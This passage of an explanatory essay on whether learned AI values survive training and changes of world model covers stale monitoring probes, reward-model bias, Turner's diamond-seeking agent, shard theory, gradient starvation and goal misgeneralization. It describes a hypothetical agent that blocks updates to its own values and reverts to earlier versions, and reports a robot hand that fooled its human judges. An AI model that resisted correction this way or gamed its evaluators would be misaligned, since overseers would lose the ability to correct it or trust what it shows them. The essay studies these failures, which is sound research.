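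*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that standard probes went stale after fine-tuning on refusals, and tested a possible remedy. A relative representation describes an input by its similarity to a set of reference inputs, called anchors, instead of by its raw coordinates. Rotating the representation space doesn't change the angle between the vectors for a warm room and a bright room, so a probe that uses such angles should still work after a rotation. On Qwen2.5-3B, one kind of anchored probe had an average performance drop of less than five points in every setting, which is below the paper's threshold for calling a probe stale.

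The worst results come from *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), where probes fitted to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Undoing a rotation recovered only about half of the drift, and full recovery required a more general linear change. The paper also reports that one training objective made the model's internal states easier to reconstruct from what a probe could read, and in doing so removed everything else. Refitting can't repair this failure, and even newly trained probes failed because the information was gone. In the example, the equivalent would be a representation that recorded only brightness. Warm and cold rooms would have the same code, and no weights could separate them. Dreamer's reward loss trains its encoder to keep whatever predicts reward.

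These studies differ in their models, probes and training, so they do not establish a general rate at which read-outs become outdated. Tsatsos tested only one distillation recipe, and the rotations of about 30 degrees in his study did not predict which probes would lose accuracy. He advises auditors to test the old probe directly on the new model, which seems sensible for any frozen read-out. The studies do not show that the models' own values became outdated. A probe stays frozen because the training process has no access to it, but a model's later layers can adapt along with its earlier ones.

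### The same preferences on different base models

The reward models that score a language model's answers usually start as language models themselves. If developers replace the starting model and reuse the human comparisons, they refit the values on a different representation. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined how much the result depends on the starting model in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

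They first had ten existing reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models words about love and relationships. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma group included five from the list of relationship words and none from the list of achievement words. The Llama group averaged 3.67 relationship words and 2.33 achievement words.

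These models came from different developers, so the researchers also trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. With a second dataset, reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 comparisons. Another group's pair of reward models showed a large gap even after more than 630,000, though that group's training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its biases as well.

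In the rotation example, two labelled rooms were enough to determine two weights. But tens of thousands of comparisons between answers evidently do not determine how a reward model ranks love and freedom, so the ranking also depends on the starting model. The starting models differed in more than their encoding, since the original Llama and Gemma already showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to these words. The experiment shows that reusing the value data does not guarantee the same values.

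### Refitting without a game to supply the rewards

Dreamer's designers know which networks to refit, but a language model's read-out may not be a separate part. If it isn't, developers cannot freeze, refit or test it on its own.

A reward model normally takes only the text of an answer as input, so rotating the language model's internal representation does not affect its scores. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes also giving it the language model's internal states, through an added module that translates between the two networks. The paper proves that this tightens a bound on the reward model's error as long as a measure of how well the translated states match is positive. If the language model's representation drifted too far from what the module had learned, the guarantee would no longer hold.

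Refitting also needs trustworthy value data. In Minecraft, it is easy to check any state for a diamond. For a goal such as honesty, developers depend on human judgments, which are expensive and sometimes wrong, or on another trained model. They could instead keep a copy of the old network, run it on stored cases and train the new read-out to match its scores. In the rotation example, this would restore the original values without any new judgments. But it would also copy the old network's mistakes and help little with distinctions that the old network never made. If the old network had represented only air temperature, for example, its scores would not determine how the new read-out should value a cold room with an infrared panel.

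## An agent trained to seek diamonds: the argument that learned values survive

AIXI-atomic fails because its designers had to define diamond before the agent knew anything about the world. A neural network can learn about diamonds first and learn to seek them afterwards, so its goal might refer to a concept that improves with the rest of its world model. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Alex Turner (2022) describes how this could work, from the start of training to superintelligence. He made up many of the details and offers the story as a template, which he expects would work with some sensible set of details.

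His goal is less demanding than the diamond maximizer's. He wants an AI that makes a great many diamonds but may value other things too. He thinks training an AI to care about only one simple quantity would be extremely hard. He picks diamonds to set aside the complexity of human values. The training counts as a success in the story even though the AI kills everyone before it makes most of its diamonds.

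### From a concept to a motive

The developers first train a large network to predict text, images and other data that contain more diamonds than usual. They then train it to imitate people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Finally, they put it in control of a robot. Turner assumes that the network's concept of diamond roughly matches the human one. The two should match if diamond is a natural abstraction, a concept that many different learners in the same environment would learn to use.

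Next comes reinforcement learning. The robot gets a reward whenever it goes near a diamond, and a policy-gradient method adjusts the weights:

θ ← θ + ηR ∇ log π(a | o)

π(a | o) is the probability of taking action a after observation o, R is the reward and η is again the step size. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations. Many changes to the weights would do that, but Turner expects training to favour simple ones that use concepts the network already has. Such a change could amount to "if there is a diamond, move towards it" or "if there is something shiny, move towards it". To discourage the second, the developers also show the robot sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects, and penalize it for approaching them.

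A robot that notices only two features can illustrate the effect of the penalties. Let d be 1 if an object is a diamond and 0 otherwise, and let s be 1 if it is shiny and 0 otherwise. The robot approaches with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w₁d + w₂s)). On average, each policy-gradient step changes the weight of each feature present by an amount proportional to R p(1 − p), where R is the reward. Both weights start at 0, so p is 0.5 and p(1 − p) is 0.25. A diamond with a reward of 1 raises both weights by 0.25, leaving out the step size. If the robot trained only on diamonds, the two weights would stay equal and it would approach sapphires too. But a sapphire with a reward of −1 lowers w₂ by 0.25 and doesn't change w₁. After one diamond and one sapphire, the robot has a weight of 0.25 on diamond and 0 on shininess.

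Turner puts this stage early because a robot that does not yet know it is in training cannot pretend to care about diamonds. The developers then set harder tasks, such as winning chess games and solving mazes, with a diamond at the end of each. They also reward the robot for choosing a 50% chance of five diamonds over two diamonds for certain. The network trains on prediction throughout, so its world model keeps changing.

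### Shards

Turner tells the story in the vocabulary of shard theory, which he developed with Quintin Pope and others. In this theory, each context-dependent influence on an agent's decisions is a shard. Turner's example is someone who wants pretzels only when a bag of them is nearby. Leon Lang, who questioned Turner about the story, wrote a simple version of the theory as a formula:

π(· | o) = softmax(Σᵢ aᵢ(o) fᵢ(o))

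For each shard i, aᵢ(o) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how active the shard is, and fᵢ(o) lists its scores for the available actions. The softmax function turns the total scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose an agent can either fetch a diamond or play a game. Its diamond shard is fully active and scores fetching 2 and playing 0. Its game shard scores fetching 0 and playing 3 but is only half active. The totals are 2 for fetching and 1.5 for playing, so the agent fetches the diamond with a probability of 62%. If the game shard becomes fully active, the total for playing rises to 3 and the probability of fetching falls to 27%, although the diamond shard hasn't changed. An agent can therefore keep a value intact and still mostly stop acting on it.

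Lang had a similar worry about the agent learning to solve mazes. Training might extend the diamond shard to cover mazes, or build a separate maze shard and make the diamond shard less active. If training built separate shards often enough, the diamond shard could lose all its influence. Turner replied that the agent would probably pick up other values, but that this was a question of degree. He added that people who try an enjoyable new activity don't usually lose the values they had before.

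### Gradient starvation

As the world model improves, the network may form more advanced concepts, including some that people would find alien, and one of these might guide its actions instead of diamond. Turner thinks otherwise, mainly because the agent already gets reward by acting on the diamond concept. Each time it plans a route to a diamond and receives a reward, training strengthens the connections between the diamond concept and the plan. Other concepts can then improve the agent's performance only slightly, so they receive little gradient, an effect machine learning researchers call gradient starvation.

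In the two-feature example, suppose the robot already approaches 99% of diamonds because of the diamond weight alone, which is then about 4.6. The factor p(1 − p) has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.01, so if the network now forms a new concept that applies to every diamond the robot meets, the new concept's weight grows about 25 times more slowly than the diamond weight did at first. By the time the robot approaches 99.9% of diamonds, the diamond weight is about 5.8 and the new one about 1.2. Turner claims only that the new concept gains some influence without replacing the old one, as happens here.

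This protection depends on the agent already doing well. If it fails half of its mazes, p(1 − p) is back at 0.25, and a concept that distinguishes good moves from bad ones better than the diamond concept does will gain weight quickly. Turner's curriculum keeps getting harder, so new concepts will often be able to increase the agent's reward. He still expects the diamond shard to end up strongest, because diamonds are the only thing present at every reward.

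The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analyses a classifier that can recognize a class by either of two features. One feature appears in every example of the class and the other in only some. The network learns the rarer feature more slowly because the common one already gives the right answer. In an experiment, the researchers altered pictures of cats and dogs so that light intensity distinguished the two animals. The animals' whiskers and shapes were still in the pictures, but the network did not learn to use them.

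*Gradient Starvation* (2020) reports a similar effect in a two-layer network with 500 hidden units, which classified points by their horizontal and vertical positions. The network learned to use both positions in one arrangement of the points. When a slight shift of the points made the horizontal position almost enough to classify them, the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard regularization methods made no difference.

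Both experiments support the mechanism, though they used classifiers rather than agents whose choices determine what they see next. They also show that starvation protects whichever feature the network learns first. In the animal pictures, the network learned the lighting first, and this starved the features people would have wanted it to learn. A robot that first learned to approach shiny things could fail to learn about diamonds for the same reason.

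One commenter on Turner's story thought that the agent's wish to keep its diamond concept might be the only thing stopping better but stranger concepts from taking over, and Turner agreed that this was possible. Another doubted that the order of learning matters much in very large networks, because their weights change so little at each step that training may act more like Bayesian inference and strengthen every helpful concept at once. This commenter conceded that larger networks usually train on more data, which might make the order matter again, but thought it too good to be true that the quirks of gradient descent would be exactly what alignment needs. Turner replied that this was not a specific reason to expect failure, and that some people seem to learn in a way that has the same useful properties.

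Lang's simpler explanation is that the diamond concept would last because it helps the agent predict the world. That seems right, but it only explains why the concept would stay in the agent's world model. The agent could still stop wanting diamonds, just as a geologist can understand diamonds very well without wanting any.

### Prototypes instead of a definition

Turner argues that the developers in his scenario don't need to specify exactly what counts as diamond, because the diamond shard's influence is a matter of degree. The more strongly a situation activates the agent's diamond concept, the more strongly the shard inclines the agent to approach. When the agent later makes plans, the same shard will steer it towards futures that contain prototypical diamonds. Turner observes that some people come to value diamonds without deciding how pure a stone must be to count as one.

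This is a good answer to the question of the carbon-14 crystal, which was a problem for the hand-written approach. An agent that makes vast numbers of ordinary diamonds has done what Turner wanted, whatever its concept implies about carbon-14. The agent can choose which diamonds to make, so it doesn't need to make borderline ones. Prototypes would help less with a goal such as never harming a person, because an agent can encounter borderline cases without looking for them.

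A powerful planner might also find something that activates its diamond concept more strongly than any real diamond does. Turner replies that he wants to spend time with his friends, but he doesn't search for whatever would most convince him that he was doing so, because he can predict that he would end up daydreaming. One commenter asked how such a search differs from thinking very hard about what to do. An agent that compared every possible plan would come across the ones that exploit flaws in its concept, even if it never set out to find them. Turner was confident there is a difference and said he was trying to explain it in other posts.

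### Errors in the labels

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agreed with most of the steps but thought the story had a fatal flaw because the developers will sometimes mislabel objects. In those cases, the rewards would match a concept of how the developers label things but not the concept of diamond, so training would strengthen the labeling concept more.

Pope, who replied first, pointed out that neuroscientists know about the brain's reward circuitry but don't usually devote their lives to activating it. He thought that learning systems rarely work out the distant process behind their rewards. Wentworth accepted part of this but said that the network only needs to pick up a simple pattern in the mistakes, not understand the whole process. He gave the example of a simulated robot hand that human judges watched through a camera. The hand learned to hold its gripper in front of a ball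 so that it seemed to be grasping the ball.

Turner suggested that if the developers rewarded 99% of approaches to cut diamonds but only 90% of approaches to uncut ones, the agent would presumably just prefer cut diamonds a little. Wentworth answered that missed rewards are fairly harmless and that the danger is rewarding the wrong thing, such as a convincing fake. "Anything that passes for a diamond" may be as natural a concept as "diamond", since real stones and good fakes both end up in jewellery.

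Much then depends on how fast a small advantage grows. Suppose the developers give 1,000 labels and mistake ten fakes for diamonds. The concept of diamond matches 990 labels, and the concept of passing for a diamond matches all 1,000. If influence is proportional to the number of correct labels, the second concept gets only about 1% more. If influence doubles with each correct label, it gets 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much. Turner expected something close to proportional growth and Wentworth expected something close to doubling, though Wentworth said his argument did not depend on the exact rate.

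Pope thought the agent would acquire many shards, each with a slightly different idea of what a diamond is. Such an agent could still end up making fakes. If it gave equal weight to being a diamond and passing for one, a real diamond would score twice as much as a fake because it meets both criteria, and the agent would choose it if offered one of each. But if the agent added up the scores of everything it made, and a fake took less than half the resources of a real diamond, it would spend its resources on fakes. Turner's remedy was to vary the training, so that many later rewards came from settings such as video games and text adventures. He expected these rewards to add little weight to the concept of passing for a diamond.

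Wentworth also noticed that the training rewards being near diamonds, not making them. It could even produce an agent that dislikes there being diamonds far away. He suggested rewarding the agent for the total amount of diamond in its surroundings. Turner accepted that the developers could add rewards for making diamonds, but thought an agent that wanted to acquire diamonds would learn to make them anyway.

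### An agent that protects its own values

In Turner's story, gradient starvation has to work only until the agent understands its own training well enough to predict how an update will change what it wants. If it mainly wants diamonds, it will see that there would be fewer diamonds if it stopped wanting them, and will avoid the change. It might test updates on copies of itself, or go back to an earlier version if its values drift. Later it settles the conflicts between its shards by combining them into one stable set of preferences, in which diamonds have a large share.

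Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that the agent's diamond value would survive this. He expects the training to produce goals that only resemble the intended one, such as glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to a diamond. Training the agent to think well enough for chess and mazes would add goals about understanding the world. Once the agent became intelligent and reflected on all these goals, the outcome it would judge best would probably be a universe full of something other than diamond.

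Turner asked why the agent would acquire only the imitations and not diamond as well. He agreed that they were one of the main ways the story could fail, but considered them a research problem that fairly simple interventions might solve. He also saw no harm in an agent that valued knowledge as well as diamonds.

Soares also argued that the result of reflection depends heavily on how the agent resolves its inner conflicts. Many people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one but could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this could decide to care more about distant victims, or that nearby victims matter no more than distant ones. The strongest feeling does not always decide the outcome. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group, feel slightly uneasy about it, and on reflection endorse the unease.

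Turner replied that values tend to lose when other strong values directly oppose them, as kindness opposes mockery. A staple shard would only compete with the diamond shard for materials, and the two could share the universe. Another participant thought that the shards most closely tied to planning, such as those for seeking power or doing science, would decide the outcome, and that the rest would be much like a person's urge to eat ice cream.

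The argument for self-protection is persuasive, but self-protection preserves only what the agent already values. If the diamond shard responds to anything that passes for a diamond, the agent will protect that error just as carefully. The agent must also use its present concepts to predict whether a future version of itself will make fewer diamonds. This is easy if an update would make it want staples, but much harder if the update would change how it divides the world into things, because the agent then faces the rebinding problem again and must translate between its old and new concepts before it can compare them.

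### What people's values suggest

Turner's best evidence that learned values can survive comes from people. In an interview on AXRP (2023), Pope argues that brains and neural networks learn in much the same way. Both get most of their abilities from predicting what they will sense next, and rewards then steer those abilities. He recommends training AI by a process as close as possible to the one that gives people their values, because it might reproduce features of those values that no one has thought to specify. He compares this with copying a painting by hand, which gives the copy brushstrokes that a photograph would lack, even though the photograph would reproduce the colours more exactly.

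People keep most of their values when they learn physics. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from 2026, argues that an agent's goals cannot easily stay fixed while growing intelligence changes its ontology. It says that competition between agents favours goals that involve becoming more intelligent over goals such as making paperclips. A commenter objected that physics students do not change their taste in art or stop having sex after a first course in quantum mechanics. The author answered that the students had not become vastly more intelligent. The commenter pointed out that, in that case, goals would change because of the growth in intelligence, not because of the change of ontology.

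Shard theory explains the students' stability by saying that a learner always uses several ontologies, depending on the situation. Its values therefore have to work across them long before it finds out that people are made of cells. Dai's explanation, as with the warm room, would be that the students never stopped using their everyday model. On either account, they had no ontological crisis. Their case is good evidence that values survive a new theory of what familiar things are made of, which is the change that AIXI-atomic cannot handle. Turner's agent would probably cope with nuclear physics for the same reason, since it would still have its everyday concept of diamond.

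Another commenter on the same post replied that finding out whether an all-powerful God exists can certainly change a person's goals. This is a change in the high-level model itself, which is the kind Demski and Garrabrant left open. Suppose people justify much of what they do by the wishes of their ancestors' spirits, and then stop believing in spirits. They could drop the values that depended on the belief, or keep them without the justification. They could honour their ancestors in a more abstract sense, or keep most of their old values and revise those that the belief had distorted. All of these are recognizable human responses, and nothing in the way people learn seems to determine which one a person will choose.

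### What "near" means on a server farm

Turner lists a change of this second kind among his open questions. The agent may at first model itself as a robot with a body in one place, then learn that its computations run on servers spread over many sites. He asks whether its value of being near diamonds would still work properly.

This discovery changes the agent's concept of itself but not its concept of diamond. If "near" means near the robot's body, the value carries over. If the agent comes to identify with the servers, the same value might lead it to pile diamonds around data centres, or to conclude that it had never been near a diamond. An agent that could run without any body might find that the value didn't apply to anything.

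While training continued, further rewards could correct a read-out that had started to measure distance from a data centre, because they would still arrive when the robot's body reached a diamond, wherever the servers were. By this point in the story, however, the agent may already be controlling its own updates. It will want to avoid any change that takes it further from diamonds, but it cannot identify those changes until it has decided whether it is located in the robot's body or in the data centre.

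Turner expected more thought to resolve this question, with help from experiments on how shards form. One commenter considered it among the hardest on his list. Wentworth's suggestion of rewarding the total amount of diamond would avoid part of the difficulty, because that goal does not mention the agent, but the developers would still have to teach the goal with rewards for the diamonds around a particular robot.

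## Values extended without warning to situations absent from training

Turner's robot has to decide what "near" means on a server farm, but it was never rewarded in a case where the answer mattered. Its read-out would still return a number, and that number could depend on accidents of training.

### Two features that always agree

The owner of the stove never had to separate feeling warm from having warm air until she bought an infrared panel. Let x be 1 if the person in a room feels warm and 0 otherwise, and let z be 1 if the air is warm and 0 otherwise. In every training room x and z agree, and the target value is 1 if both are present and 0 if neither is. The read-out is linear:

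V = w₁x + w₂z

Both weights start at 0. With the loss ½(1 − V)² on a warm room, each step of gradient descent adds η(1 − V)x to w₁ and η(1 − V)z to w₂. Since x and z are both 1, the weights grow equally until they add up to 1, and each ends at 0.5.

The read-out now scores every training room correctly. It gives the room with the infrared panel, where x is 1 and z is 0, a score of 0.5, which nobody chose. Weights of (1, 0) would have fitted the training rooms just as well and scored the new room 1, and weights of (0, 1) would have scored it 0. If the training had also included lukewarm rooms worth 0.5, an agent that chose by score would treat the new room exactly like one of them, so the score does not mark the new room's value as uncertain.

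The new room's score also depends on details unrelated to warmth. If the weights had started at 0.3 and −0.1, they would have ended at 0.7 and 0.3, and the new room would score 0.7. If the network represented feeling warm with a 2 instead of a 1, that feature's weight would grow faster and the new room would score 0.8.

A feature that is always 0 in training has no effect on the loss, so its weight receives no gradient. Suppose y marks smoke, which no training room contained, and its weight started at 0.3. The weight stays at 0.3, and a warm room full of smoke scores 1.3, more than any room in the training data. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks unused weights towards 0, would instead make the agent indifferent to smoke, which isn't what the owner wants either.

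Refitting the read-out on the old cases repaired it after a change of encoding, but refitting can't help here because the old cases don't determine how the values should apply to new situations.

### CoinRun, mazes and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed the same problem in agents that play simple video games. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It differs from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random.

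In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, after dodging enemies and obstacles. Researchers trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, and then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels in their paper *CoinRun*. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in its path.

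Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic. Across 950 images, its estimates of future reward were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the actor had learned to move right, though the designers wanted neither. Someone who inspected only the critic would have mispredicted the agent's behavior.

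In another game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only the chests give a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, half the keys were useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

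It isn't always clear whether an agent is pursuing a goal, so the researchers proposed a test. It compares how probable the agent's path is under a mixture of goal-seeking agents and under a mixture of fixed rules that react only to what is directly ahead. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the place where the goal used to be came from a goal-seeking agent, and 0.07 for paths that were mostly random. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds.

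### Which feature the value attaches to

In one of Langosco's mazes, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent could then choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had generalized by colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, and then tested them on pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. Shape usually affected these agents' choices more than colour did, which Brown and Young attribute to the convolutional networks they used. But Langosco's agents also had convolutional networks, so a designer couldn't safely predict from the type of network whether an agent would generalize by colour or by shape.

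The agents' choices among the unfamiliar objects were mostly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a single score per object to the agent's choices in some of the 276 pairs. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Nothing in training had required consistent preferences about these objects. An observer who took consistency as a sign that a value was working properly would have noticed nothing wrong.

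Many of the agents were trained in two stages with different goals, and Brown and Young model what happens to the first goal. The simplest case of their model is the same as the warm-room example. Suppose all weights start at 0 and training stops when the goal object has a value of 1. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red ring, it starts with a value of 0.5 because it is red. Training divides the missing 0.5 equally between the ring's two features, so "red" rises to 0.75 and "ring" to 0.25, while "cross" stays at 0.5. This agent would prefer a blue cross to a blue ring, although its latest training rewarded only rings.

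The real agents showed the same effects. Values from the first stage persisted, shared features grew stronger, and a new feature gained less if the agent already valued something else about the object. This supports Turner's claim that values learned early can last and hinder the learning of later ones. The full model, which also allows for features that the network learns faster or does not fully distinguish, fitted the data better than the simpler alternatives. However, a version that ignored the order of training fitted nearly as well, so order accounts for a fairly small part of the differences. All the agents ran in small mazes, and the researchers trained each one only once.

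### Training on cases where the features separate

The obvious remedy is to put such cases in the training data. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly improved the results. The training cases do not have to cover every position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

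Rare cases can still have too little effect. Suppose a mouse gets 1 point for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner scores at least 0.99 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can leave this habit alone. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this and study an alternative. They define an agent's regret in a level θ as the difference between the best possible expected score and its own:

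G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here π is the agent's policy and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. For the corner-running mouse, these levels are the mazes with cheese outside the corner, where its regret is 1. The researchers prove that if an agent is within ε of the best possible result against a perfect adversary, its score on any mixture of the available levels is at most ε below the best score.

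Real adversaries are imperfect. In the experiments, the share of levels that distinguish the two goals ranged from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10% to learn the right goal in the cheese game and in a version of keys and chests, and about 1% in a third game. Every regret-based method learned the right goal in the cheese game at 1%. The strongest, which also edits levels and is given the best possible score in each, succeeded in all three games at every non-zero share tested. But when it instead estimated the best possible score from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests, because the agent had seldom done well enough by chance to show what was possible.

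Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. Both assumptions are reasonable for a maze. But the designers of a heating system could train it on rooms with infrared panels only if they had thought of such rooms and decided what reward to give in them.

### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Armstrong's approach is meant for cases where nobody made that decision in advance. He calls the problem model splintering. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, illustrates it with the definition of death. People used to define death as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and went together with permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant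 surgeons for killing their patients. According to the primer, all concepts outside mathematics are collections of correlated features and can splinter when the correlations fail.

A value splinters if several natural ways to extend it agree on all the old cases but disagree on cases that now occur. In the warm room example, any pair of weights that add up to 1 agrees with the old values. The extensions must be natural because otherwise one could always invent an extension that makes an exception for a single room, and every value would count as splintered. Deciding which extensions are natural is a large part of the difficulty.

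Transplant surgery split the concept of death by changing the world. A value can also split when the agent's model becomes more detailed, even if the world stays the same, as when a system that recorded only "warm" starts to record air and skin temperature separately. Monitoring the environment for unusual events could detect the transplant, but detecting the change in how the system records warmth requires checking the model itself.

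Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to new circumstances while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Armstrong said on AXRP that a concept sometimes has one clear extension and sometimes several. In his scheme, a system that finds several can either ask people or act in a way that respects all of them.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on CoinRun with an algorithm that belongs to their company, Aligned AI. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels without rewards, with the coin in new places. The algorithm compared the agent's observations with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while an agent that maximized the average of the two candidates got it in 65.42%. In another version,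 a person looked at two images, one typical of each candidate, and picked the correct one. That agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

This is an improvement from very little human input, but CoinRun is a favourable test because the list had only two candidates and one of them was correct. Averaging also suits a game where the agent can collect the coin and then continue to the end. It would help less with a choice between warm air and warm skin if the owner could afford to heat only one.

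### Noticing that a case is new

An agent can ask about a separation only if something detects it. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies a CoinRun agent that can ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help consistently improved the agent's performance, but when its internal state was used to decide when to ask, it asked only after making mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin. That would be worse than the warm-room example, where the network represents both features. An agent such as Dreamer, which also learns to reconstruct the image, would probably keep more information about the coin.

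Another common approach is to train an ensemble, several networks with different random starting weights, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. In the warm-room example, a network whose weights start at a and b gives the infrared room a score of 0.5 + (a − b)/2. If all the starting weights are within 0.01 of 0, every network scores the room between 0.49 and 0.51. The networks barely disagree, so the ensemble gives little warning that the training data left the room's score undetermined.

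Diversification methods deal with this by training the networks to give different predictions. Armstrong and colleagues describe one that trains a single network with several outputs and penalizes related predictions on new, unlabelled data. In the example, this could push one output towards weights of (1, 0) and another towards (0, 1). The first would then score the infrared room 1 and the second would score it 0, exposing the ambiguity. The method still needs examples of the new kind of room, but nobody has to label their value.

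Arbital's *inductive ambiguity* suggests looking for features that the rewarded cases share but the learned concept leaves out. One way is to generate random instances of the concept and test whether a second network can tell them from the rewarded cases. If the concept were "being at the right-hand end", many of the generated scenes would lack the coin that appeared in every rewarded scene.

A detector of unfamiliar cases could also report anything that looks unusual, but most unusual things don't matter. Suppose one case in 1,000 splits a value, and a detector flags 90% of those cases and 1% of all others. About 11 out of 12 flags would then be false alarms, and the people answering them might soon stop paying attention.

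Arbital's other suggestion is to draw a narrower, more conservative boundary around the training cases. In the warm-room example, a conservative agent would count a room as warm only if x and z were both 1. But which boundary is cautious depends on what the agent is about to do. A hospital system that decides when to stop treatment should require every sign of death, while one that calls for help should react to any one of them.

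### Do pretrained models extend concepts as people do?

The agents in these games began with random weights and learned about coins from only one game. A large language model is trained on text that mentions coins in thousands of settings before anyone trains it to pursue a goal, so one might expect it to extend "get the coin" roughly as a person would.

The evidence for this is indirect and mixed. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes research in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice, made it misbehave much more broadly. The developers would not have wanted this, but people can understand the extension, since someone who gives harmful advice may well be untrustworthy in other ways. But fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences has had a similar effect, and few people would expect someone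 to be dangerous because of their taste. The reward models built on Llama and Gemma kept different biases after identical training, which also suggests that pretraining does not lead every model to the same extension.

Language-model agents also face a version of the CoinRun problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that human feedback may reward answers that only look correct, and that over a long task even a small difference between looking correct and being correct can affect many later actions. Developers sometimes use a reward model that checks each step of the agent's reasoning, but an agent that collects useless keys could pass these checks because it makes no mistake in any single step. According to the survey, the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics, where each step can be checked separately, and does not show that the reward model would detect an agent pursuing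 the wrong objective over a long task.

A model could agree with people on every ordinary case and still differ from them in new ones. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the different goal elsewhere. In the warm-room example, a person with weights of (1, 0) and a model with weights of (0, 1) would agree about a million rooms heated by stoves. Checking more of these rooms wouldn't reveal the difference, because x and z match in all of them.

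A stronger test would use questions that were once new but that people have since settled. Researchers could train a model on text written before the first heart transplant, describe the operation to it, and compare its judgment with the one people eventually reached. Good results on many such questions would support the claim that the model extends concepts as people do. They would help less with questions people have not settled, such as whether two copies of one mind are one person or two.

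## When a concept must survive a change of theory: natural latents

Turner's story about the diamond-seeking robot works only if the network shares the human concept of diamond and keeps it as its world model improves. The main argument for expecting this is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth has developed since about 2020. The hypothesis is that most physical systems each have a short summary containing everything that matters for predicting things far away from them, that everyday human concepts are roughly these summaries, and that many other kinds of learner would come to use the same ones.

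A gear contains a vast number of jiggling atoms, for example, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to the gear's angle. Chaos often makes the other details unpredictable. When balls bounce in a box without losing energy, a tiny uncertainty about one ball's position grows with every collision, and soon nobody can predict where any ball will be. But the number of balls and their total energy stay the same. A learner that must predict the later state of the box therefore has good reason to represent those two quantities and little reason to track each ball.

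### The pointers problem

Wentworth explains why this matters for values in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about trees, cars and other people, but their senses deliver only light and sound. Trees and people are latent variables in their world models, which means that the model infers them and never observes them directly. Wentworth represents a person as an agent that chooses the action a with the highest value of

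E[u(Λ) | a]

where Λ stands for the latent variables, u is the utility function, and the agent's own model supplies the probabilities.

The agent cares about the actual values of these variables, not only its estimates of them. Someone who hopes that a friend who vanished ten years ago is happy wants the friend to be happy, not merely to believe it. But the variables belong to her model, and some may not correspond to anything in the world. If she values the happiness of ghosts, an AI built to help her has two bad options. It can use her model, which contains ghosts and may predict badly, or a better model without ghosts, which gives her utility function no input.

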